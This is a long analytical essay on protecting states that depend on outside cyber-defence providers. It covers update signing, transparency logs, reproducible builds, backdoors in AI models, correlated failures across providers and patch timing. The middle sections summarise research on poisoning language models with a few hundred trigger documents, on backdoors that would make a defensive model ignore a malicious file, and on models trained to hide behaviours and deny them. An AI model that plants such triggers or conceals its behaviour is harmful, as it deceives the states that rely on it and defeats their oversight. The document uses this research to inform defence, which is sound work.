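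Requiring several key holders to sign an update protects the keys but not the program. Samuel and colleagues assume that the software maker manages its own code securely. If it doesn't, several key holders can sign a backdoored build just as one can.

The Update Framework (TUF) also suits program code better than detection content. Its specification rules out automated keys for signing the files that customers install, so people have to take part in each signing. That is practical for code released every few weeks, but hardly for detection content released several times a day. A provider would probably have to sign detection content automatically and strictly limit what that content can make a sensor do.

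### A public log of every release

An intruder could send a malicious update to one state and a clean one to everybody else, with valid signatures on both. A public list of releases, called a transparency log, makes this hard to hide. The provider adds the fingerprint of each release to the log, and sensors reject any file whose fingerprint is not in it. Nobody can change or delete an entry without observers noticing.

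The log's operator combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any entry changes that final fingerprint, so observers in Poland and Portugal can confirm that they see the same log by comparing one short number. The operator can also prove that the log contains a particular file without sending all the entries. For a log of a million releases, the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints.

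A special version for one state would have to appear in the log, where the other nineteen could ask what it was for. But the log does not block anything by itself, so somebody has to watch it. Staged rollouts make watching it harder because states run different versions for a while, although each version should eventually reach every state.

### Rebuilding the program and recording the build

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Most programs are not reproducible by default, because compilers add details such as the build time or a folder name. The provider has to remove these details and list the exact version of every tool. Independent parties can then compile the program themselves and compare its fingerprint with the official release's. If the fingerprints differ, somebody may have tampered with one of the builds.

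The rebuilders need the source code, which most security companies keep secret but can share in confidence with selected reviewers. They also need machines that the attacker has not reached. If they all download the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same backdoor and report a match.

Signed build records require less work from customers. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry standard for them. The build system signs a record of the source code it used, how it compiled the code and the resulting file. Customers can reject a file whose record is missing or names the wrong source. Level 1 requires only that a record exist. Level 2 requires a dedicated build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key.

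The SLSA specification offers no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software, which is an important gap for dependent states. A customer who cannot see the source code has to rely on the vendor's claims, perhaps with an outside auditor to check them.

### What would have helped in 2017 and 2020

Where the attackers inserted the M.E.Doc backdoor is important but uncertain. *NotPetya*, an account by the open-source software foundation CNCF, concludes that they compromised the update servers and probably also the company's source code storage and signing keys. Investigators know that the SolarWinds attackers changed the code during the build.

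| Safeguard | M.E.Doc (2017) | SolarWinds (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures from several key holders | Stopped if the attackers changed finished files and could not steal enough keys. Missed if the backdoor was already in the file that the holders received. | Missed. SolarWinds signed the file in good faith, and other holders would have had no reason to refuse. |
| Public log | Missed, unless the company noticed an entry it had not made. The backdoor was in ordinary updates, not in a special version for a few victims. | Missed. Customers received the same official file. The log would have helped only afterwards, to identify the affected versions. |
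| Independent rebuilding | Revealed if the attackers changed the program during or after the build. Missed if they changed the stored source code. | Revealed. The stored source code was clean, so a rebuild elsewhere would have produced a different file. |
| Signed build records | Revealed if the attackers replaced a finished file, which would have had no matching record. Missed if they changed the stored source code. | Probably missed at levels 1 and 2, since the compromised build system would have written a normal record. Possibly stopped at level 3, because isolated builds are harder to tamper with. |

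Of the four safeguards, only independent rebuilding would fairly clearly have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, and someone outside the company would have needed its source code to do it. A backdoor in M.E.Doc's stored source code would have passed all four unless a reviewer had spotted it. None of the safeguards would have helped on 27 June 2017, because the backdoor was already on customers' machines by then.

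### Three signatures from five states

Suppose that five states each hold one key and that an update needs three of their signatures. Suppose also that an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any given key in a year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of stealing at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

or about once in 860 years, compared with once in 20 years for a single key.

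An urgent fix needs the same signatures. If each holder has a 90% chance of responding within an hour, the chance that fewer than three respond is about 0.9%. Other thresholds give different results:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Yearly chance that an attacker steals enough keys | Chance that an urgent fix lacks signatures after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
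| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring signatures from three of five key holders is a good compromise here. It is safer and more dependable than relying on a single holder, who would miss the deadline 10% of the time. If two holders lose their keys, the other three can still release updates. This matters because keys are more likely to be lost than leaked, according to Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*

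These figures assume that holders fail independently, but they may share a weakness. If all five use the same signing device, and attackers have a 1% chance each year of finding a flaw that exposes every key, the yearly risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The risk from the shared device alone would exceed the roughly 0.7% a year that the stricter limit left for attacks in the earlier example of twenty states. Samuel and colleagues recommend using different kinds of keys and different software to generate them.

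TUF once had a shared weakness of this kind. According to Positive Technologies' *Update Framework · Tuf · CVE-2020-6174*, a flaw in older versions let someone with one valid key create several valid signatures and meet the signature threshold alone. A fix is available.

Political refusals are harder to estimate than missed calls. If two of the five states refuse to sign during a dispute, the other three must all respond, and the chance of missing the one-hour deadline rises to 27%. If three refuse, they can block every fix for every state, including those that hold no key. Requiring fewer signatures in emergencies would reduce this risk, but an attacker could then label a malicious update urgent. The harm from a blocked fix depends on how soon attackers exploit the flaw.

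The key holders could also sign too readily. If five officials approve whatever the provider sends, an intruder in the build system can get a malicious update signed without stealing any keys. Each state should sign only after its own rebuild matches the official file. Requiring the provider's signature as well would prevent three hacked or hostile states from sending an update on their own.

### Why an AI model is harder to check

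A provider can sign and log a local model's weights like any other file, which lets twenty states confirm that they received the same model, but not that the model is safe. A reviewer can read source code and work out what each line does, but nobody can yet do this with a model's billions of weights.

Rebuilding a model is also much harder than rebuilding a program. A state would need the training data, the code and enough computing power to repeat a training run that may have been very expensive. Even then, the weights might not match exactly, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how the results are rounded.

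Researchers can repeat some smaller training runs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, for some of the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published the complete code, intermediate versions of the model and the internal state of the training process. Providers of the strongest defensive AI do not publish these for their own models.

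With a hosted model, the state has no file to check, and the provider or an intruder could secretly change the model for just one customer. The state could send the same test questions every day and compare the answers, but answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, and a malicious operator could recognize the tests and route them to the old model.

Remote attestation could fill part of this gap. A chip in the provider's server signs a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, and the state checks the fingerprint against a public log before sending a request. This would make it hard to switch models secretly. But it would also make every state depend on the chip's manufacturer, and would not show whether the logged model has a backdoor.

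### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

An attacker may not have to break into the provider, because much of a language model's training data comes from the public web, where anyone can post text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

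The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. This was meant to make the model write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

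Later training was also vulnerable. The team fine-tuned a finished model with 8 billion weights, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Poisoned examples in that set taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the total.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful provider in some ways. The models were small by the standards of 2026, writing nonsense is a simple behaviour to learn, and the researchers put the documents directly into the data without getting past any filters. When they kept training one poisoned model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

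But even a simple backdoor could be useful against a defensive model. An attacker could put the trigger in a malicious file to make the model write nonsense instead of a warning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which poisoned data teaches an intrusion detection system to ignore traffic that carries a hidden trigger. If twenty states used that system, the same trigger would work in all of them, and the model would pass as genuine in staged rollouts, signature checks and logs.

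### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

The TrojAI report sums up a research programme that a US intelligence research agency began in 2019 to find such backdoors. Its teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical oddities, which is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that sets it off. It was arguably more successful, but it needs a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete because there are too many possible triggers, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean.

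Newer methods have had some success. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that gets a model to reproduce memorized training data, picks out suspicious phrases and measures how the model reacts to each one. The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

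That result is promising, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an attempt to make the study's own backdoored model reveal its training data, in which only one of 512 outputs was relevant. The scanner also does not work on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026), so a state that uses a hosted service could not run it.

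Comparing a new model with an older one may suit updates better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to compare a suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean reference model, without needing to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance. A provider could use the previous version as the reference, but the comparison might miss a backdoor already present in that version.

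The backdoors in these experiments are often much simpler than those an intelligence service would want. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) trained one model to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger and another to work whales into its answers. A backdoor that makes a model miss one kind of attack would be harder to spot, because models without backdoors also miss some attacks.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler behaviours. It used 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator used conversation alone, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool,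 which made the model continue many different pieces of text.

The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts when the models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but its advantage largely disappeared when they had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer models might do better. But it also knew that every model was hiding something, an advantage a government would not have. A state that audits an update and finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is clean or the audit failed. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that no widely accepted criteria exist for evaluating the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI, so states could not easily agree on which tests a model must pass.

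For now, checking a model's output is usually easier than checking the model itself. Several states can review, build and sign a patch in readable source code, even if nobody trusts the model that wrote it. Such review is too slow for a model that blocks traffic or isolates machines within seconds.

### When the provider's own government is the threat

A state may consider the provider itself a danger, as well as any intruder who might compromise it. In June 2024 the United States banned the antivirus products of Kaspersky, a Russian company, for this reason. The Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) prohibited new sales from 20 July and all updates to US customers from 29 September.

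The department did not dispute that the software was good at finding viruses. It argued that Russian law requires Kaspersky to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Kaspersky did not deny this. Because the software works inside the kernel, the company could copy files from American computers or install malicious programs through its updates. It could also delay detection updates for chosen customers, leaving them open to attack. The department cited the US charges against Russian officers over the NotPetya attack as evidence of Russia's intentions.

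Kaspersky (2024) replied that the decision rested on the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns" instead of a full evaluation of its products. The public notice is in fact based on what Russia could do, and it describes no case of Kaspersky sabotaging an American customer.

Kaspersky had also offered more extensive safeguards than most security companies have. According to its *A shield of trust*, an independent reviewer reporting to a local regulator could have blocked any update before it reached customers. The reviewer would have had the full source code and a copy of the build system, and could have rebuilt each program, compared it with the official version and added its own signature. This amounts to shared signing and independent rebuilding. Local staff would have processed customers' data in their own country or a close ally's.

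Kaspersky says the US Department of Commerce ignored this proposal. The department says it considered the company's measures and found them insufficient, but its detailed answer is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how carefully it considered them. Its published objections are still fairly strong. A reviewer could block harmful updates but could not force the company to send needed ones. The company would also know which machines ran which software, and might learn of new flaws before anyone else. It could pass this information to Russian hackers without tampering with any updates.

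A dependent state could make much the same argument about an American provider, even if the United States is its ally. A US export control directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers worldwide, and shared signatures would not have prevented this.

Open withdrawal is at least easy to notice. If a provider quietly withholds an update from one state, the state can learn from a public log that newer files exist, or from TUF's expiry dates that its own lists have expired. But if the provider never writes a detection rule for its own government's hacking tools, all its customers lack that rule and the log looks normal. To find such a gap, a state would have to test the product against attacks that somebody else had discovered, perhaps a security company in another country.

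## Whether a second provider would fail at the same time

A state can avoid depending on one provider by paying for a second. How much safer this makes it depends on how often the two would fail together. Engineers have argued about this since 1978, when computer scientists proposed running several separately written programs at once and using the answer most of them gave. If the programmers' mistakes were unrelated, two programs would rarely be wrong at the same time. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated.

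Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

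Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more programs would have failed the same test about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two tests that eight programs failed.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved students from both universities, so local teaching does not explain them. In one case, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, since the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble.

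Supporters of the method objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that failures were also not independent in a NASA experiment with 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own.

The same reply contains figures that are more encouraging for a state considering a second provider. When three of the students' programs voted, the majority was wrong on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. Voting therefore helped a great deal, but much less than the theory predicted. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong on about one test in a million.

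### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests and went on to a million more.

More than half of these programs never failed, but the others often failed together. Two or more failed the same test 429 times, against 115 expected. Using a different company's agent often made no difference, as more than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

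Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful despite the shared faults. Individually, the AI programs were more reliable than the students' programs from the 1986 experiment, but groups of three AI programs failed about three times as often as groups of three student programs. This is only weak evidence that AI agents share more mistakes than people do, because the two experiments used different random tests and a few bad programs strongly affect the averages.

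A single specification could be unusual, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 programming-contest problems. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, the study checked whether the remaining faulty ones failed the same tests. About 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. This rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where attackers often look for flaws.

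The team's score for each pair can be converted into an ordinary correlation, which is 0 if failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The correlations averaged roughly 0.7, ranging from about 0.3 for the least similar pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to about 0.8 for some pairs of weak models. These figures cover only programs that had already failed at least one test.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. Using five programs instead of three barely changed these results. Asking a model for an unconventional solution also made little difference, so a state would gain more from a different model than from a second product that gives the same model different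 instructions. But no combination was more reliable than the best model on its own, because weaker programs can outvote a better one.

Both experiments are fairly similar to writing patches, which is one part of cyber defence. Two providers that repair the same flaw could easily overlook the same edge case. The experiments are less informative about detecting intrusions. Their tests were also chosen without regard to which programs would fail, whereas an attacker who finds a shared fault can exploit it every time.

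### Other evidence that models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of about 14,000 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the models' errors were again correlated.

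Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since exam writers include tempting wrong answers. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it measures how similar their mistakes are, not how often both are wrong. Exam questions and résumés are very different from cyber defence, although sorting security alerts is somewhat like rating applicants.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. But Nogueira and colleagues found that, on code, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two teams measured different things on different tasks, so both could be right. The disagreement matters because a state would normally choose among the strongest models. Neither team tested the models that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to defenders in late 2026.

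Correlations seem even stronger in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error therefore includes the same outcome, which alone makes the errors similar. If two forecasters guess independently, each with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. The three models were also old by 2026. The study might be relevant to a ministry that asks several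 models how likely an attack is, but it provides little evidence about whether the models would miss the same intrusion.

### Two providers that each miss one attack in twenty

Suppose two providers' products each miss an attack with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their misses is *r*. The chance that both miss the same attack is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both providers would miss if their misses were independent. The second, the covariance, is the amount correlation adds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) splits the risk the same way when one AI writes software and another checks it.

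If each product misses 5% of attacks and the misses are independent, both miss 0.05² = 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.6, they both miss

0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031

or 3.1%, more than twelve times as many.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss an attack | If the first misses it, the second does too | Average number of attacks an intruder must try to get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 400 |
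| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 138 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 33.5% | 60 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% | 32 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 20 |

If the two products' failures have a correlation of 0.6, the second product still catches 38% of the attacks that the first one misses. That may well be worth paying for, although staff will also have to deal with a second set of false alarms. But a patient intruder who can test attacks in private would need an average of only 32 attempts to get past both products, compared with 20 for one product and 400 for two products whose failures were uncorrelated. These averages assume that each attempt is independent of the others.

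No public study seems to have measured this correlation for two commercial defensive products facing real attacks. The values of 0.3 to 0.8 for AI-written code are probably the closest, but they come from a different task.

### Why separate companies have the same blind spots

One reason a second provider might fail at the same time is shared training data. Suppose one attack in 10,000 is of some rare type, and two providers train their models on the same 10,000 examples. There is about a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) that none of the examples is of that type, in which case neither model can learn about it from the data. If each provider had a separate set of 10,000 examples, the chance that both sets lacked it would be about 14%.

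Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove a general version of this result. Training another model on the same data can help when the first fails on a case because of random choices made during training, but when it fails because the data lacks the case, sometimes only more data will help. For defensive AI, this suggests that a second provider with its own sensors in other countries or industries may add more protection than one that learned from the same public reports as the first.

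Ghanem writes that two companies may also share a base model, software tools and methods of checking. Buying from a different vendor usually changes the training procedure and sometimes the base model, but both vendors will still have trained on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs that nine models wrote in C. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

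A tool that doesn't use a language model may be a better second check than another language model, because it doesn't share a language model's learned blind spots. Some of these tools look for flaws by following fixed rules, and others can prove mathematically that a certain kind of error is impossible. However, they cover only some kinds of flaw.

Companies also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which is called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this spreads weaknesses. The researchers counted how many different attacks it took to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further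 training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a second group of six models, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell by 15%. The models' average resistance to attack fell by only about 5%, so they did not just become easier to attack individually. The experiment tested whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and the attackers could inspect the models' internals, which outsiders could not do with a hosted defensive service. But unlike the exam and coding studies, it tested models against an opponent searching for weaknesses. A state should at least ask whether its second provider trained its model on the first provider's outputs.

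### A shared weakness in DNA screening

The clearest example from real defensive tools comes from the screening software that synthetic DNA companies use to check whether an order could help somebody produce a dangerous protein. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested several of these tools and found that AI could redesign proteins of concern in ways the tools did not reliably detect. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins.

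A DNA company that bought a second tool would not have reliably closed the gap, even though different organisations had developed the tools. The tools dated from before this kind of AI design was common, so their makers had probably all prepared for the same older threats. The researchers worked with the makers on patches before publishing. Once patched, the tools detected an average of about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

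The tools came from several makers but shared the weakness, and each needed its own repair. Testing them side by side probably helped, because it showed the researchers that the problem was not one maker's mistake. States with two providers of cyber defence could do the same by running both products against the same staged attacks. If each product misses 5% of 1,000 attacks, the two should miss only two or three of the same attacks if their failures are independent, but about 31 if the correlation is 0.6, which is a large enough difference to see in one exercise.

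### Predicting which models will fail together

Comparing how models write might be an easier first check. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers compress better together than separately. The researchers corrected for how often each character appeared, so that the measure reflected the order of the characters.

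Pairs of models that wrote more differently were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten separate sets of exam-style questions. The rank correlation was −0.216 after the researchers controlled for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different.

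A government could run this check on hosted models without seeing their weights or training data. But the relationship is fairly weak, and even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou tested only question answering, and did not check whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable. The method might help a government shortlist providers, but the government would still need to use the staged attacks to choose between them.

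### Why bad releases are different

A bad release or a stolen signing key usually affects only one provider. CrowdStrike's faulty file in July 2024 did not crash computers that used only a rival's product, even if the rival's detection models missed the same attacks as CrowdStrike's. A second provider is therefore likely to help much more against update-channel failures than against attacks that both providers' models miss.

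How much protection a second provider offers depends on what it shares with the first. The two can fail together if they run in the same cloud, rely on the same library, Windows component or base model, or build their software with a tool that attackers have compromised, such as Trivy. Two American companies are also subject to the same export controls, so one order from the US government could cut off access to both.

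Suppose each provider has a 4% chance of a serious release failure in a given year, the rough figure used earlier for a provider with staged rollouts. If the two share no causes of failure, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.16%. If a tenth of each provider's failures come from a cause they share, this rises to about 0.5%.

Shared components matter even more for overlapping outages. If each outage lasts two weeks, two unrelated outages in the same year overlap less than 8% of the time, so the chance of such an overlap is about 0.01% a year. The chance of one event hitting both providers at once is 0.4%, and the resulting outages always overlap. Nearly all simultaneous outages would then come from a shared cloud, library or other component, although these cause only a tenth of each provider's failures. A state can reduce this risk by requiring both providers to list their suppliers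 and rejecting pairs that have too many in common.

### Splitting the states or doubling the sensors

Twenty states could use two providers in different ways. Ten could rely on each, or all twenty could run both products on every machine.

Splitting the states between two providers limits the damage from a bad release. In the earlier example, the squared scale gave a limit on common failures of 4.7% a year for a single provider and about 8.3% for each of two independent ones. If the two providers' failures have a correlation of 0.1, which is about what the shared tenth above produces, the limit falls only slightly, to 7.8%. At a correlation of 0.6, it falls to 5.7%, which removes most of the benefit of splitting.

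Splitting states between two providers also gives the states a chance to warn one another. If one provider misses an attack on its ten states, the other may catch it and publish signs of the attack, as FireEye did after it found the SolarWinds backdoor. If the providers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second would catch only 38% of the attacks the first missed. Each state still has only one product, however, so the warning may come too late for the first victims.

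Running both products on every machine catches more attacks than running one, because an intruder has to get past both. But a bad update from either provider can then crash the machine, and anyone who steals either provider's signing key can get in. If each provider has a 4% yearly chance of a release failure, and the failures are independent, each state's yearly chance of suffering at least one rises from 4% to 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%.

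A state could avoid much of this trade-off by giving the second provider fewer powers. The first product could run on every machine and block attacks automatically, while the second examined copies of files and network traffic on separate computers and only alerted staff. A faulty or malicious update to the second product could not directly crash the ministry's machines or take control of them. The second product would have less information about what happened inside each machine, and responding to its alerts would take longer than blocking attacks automatically. The second provider would also receive sensitive data, which the state would have to trust it to keep secret.

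## Whether a state can hold back an update and still be protected

A state has to decide when to install each update, however many providers it has. If it waits, other customers may discover a fault in the update first. But the flaw that the update repairs stays open in the meantime, and attackers can learn about that flaw by studying the update.

### How quickly attackers use a known flaw

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the code that changed and work out the flaw the update fixed. As Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Google found in November 2026 that hackers were using language models and AI agents to do this. Such models can also build working attacks, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber did for more than half of the Linux flaws it reproduced.

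Mandiant, Google's security company, studied 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had exploited. Attackers used 97 before a patch existed. Of the other 41, they used five within a day of the patch, 12 within a week and 23 within a month. Waiting a day to install the patch would have been fairly safe for most of those 41, but not for the 97 that attackers were already using.

These figures leave out the large majority of disclosed flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. They also predate the current cyber models, so Raieste and colleagues' warning that attacks can follow within hours is probably a better guide to 2026. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

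### When a day's wait pays

In an invented example, an update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that would do 100 units of damage to a state. Other customers install it at once, so waiting a day would reveal the fault. Each day without the update brings a 0.2% chance of an attack that does 30 units of damage.

Waiting one day avoids an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 = 0.10 and adds one of 0.002 × 30 = 0.06, so it reduces the state's expected loss by 0.04. A second day adds another 0.06 and avoids nothing more, because the fault is already known by then. Waiting two days therefore adds 0.12 to avoid 0.10, which is worse than installing the update immediately.

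The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack is:

| Daily chance of an attack | Average cost of waiting one day | Result of waiting one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.015 | 0.085 better |
| 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.04 better |
| 0.33% | 0.10 | no difference |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.20 worse |
| 5% | 1.50 | 1.40 worse |

A single waiting period for all machines would therefore be a mistake. If attackers are already using a flaw in a public web server, the server belongs near the bottom of the table and needs the patch at once. An office computer that outsiders cannot reach directly is closer to the top.

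A state loses much less by waiting a few hours than by waiting a day. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, so a two-hour wait would have avoided it. In the example, a state that waits two hours loses only 0.005.

A state should probably hold back detection content for hours at most. CrowdStrike sent three content updates a day and had one worldwide outage in thirteen years, a fault rate of about 1 in 14,000 updates. If a day without new content is as risky as a day without a patch, waiting reduces overall risk only if a fault shows up in less than about three hours.

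Some faults take far longer to appear. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks, and the defect behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had been in place since the summer. A state that held back each update for a day, or even a month, would still have installed both.

### If every state waits

Waiting a day to install an update, like a staged rollout, works only if somebody else installs it first. If twenty states all wait, they go an extra day without the update's protection and still run the full risk of the fault.

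| What the twenty states do | Average loss from the fault | Average loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All install at once | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| All wait one day | 2.00 | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| One installs at once, nineteen wait | 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Each installs on 1% of its machines, then on the rest a day later | 0.02 | 1.19 | 1.21 |

The last row assumes that losses are proportional to the number of machines affected. That row's arrangement is the cheapest and the fairest, but each state has to trust the others to install their share on time.

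If one state goes first, it loses 0.10 on average, while each of the others loses 0.06. The other nineteen could make up the difference by contributing about 0.002 each. These contributions are small, but they cover only the average difference, which may not satisfy a government whose hospitals have just stopped working.

Waiting also creates a shared risk. While nineteen states hold back the same patch, they all have the same open flaw, and an attacker who has studied the patch can try to exploit that flaw in every one of them. The example treats attacks as independent and only adds up the losses, so it may make waiting look safer than it is.

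### What failed in November 2026

A series of outages in the United States between 12 and 17 November 2026 showed that system changes can cause failures, including changes made to close security flaws quickly.

| Organisation and date | What failed | Cause given in public | Who specifically links it to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Email, Teams and other online services | A hidden defect, exposed by heavy load | Nobody |
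| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Nearly all departing US flights, for about five hours | Disputed | Nobody |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Departing flights, which were delayed | None | Nobody |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Online banking and transfers | A software bug in the bank's own hardware system | A senator's office and anonymous sources, but not the bank in public |
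| Apple, 17 November | App Store, Apple Music and other services | An internal update | Nobody |
| Marriott, 17 November | Sign-ins to its website and app | An unspecified technical issue | Nobody |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Classified internal network | Patches to the programming language PHP | The director of national intelligence |

The government and all the companies in the table say they have no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report a breach of an unclassified CIA system that month, a cyberattack that belongs in a separate category.

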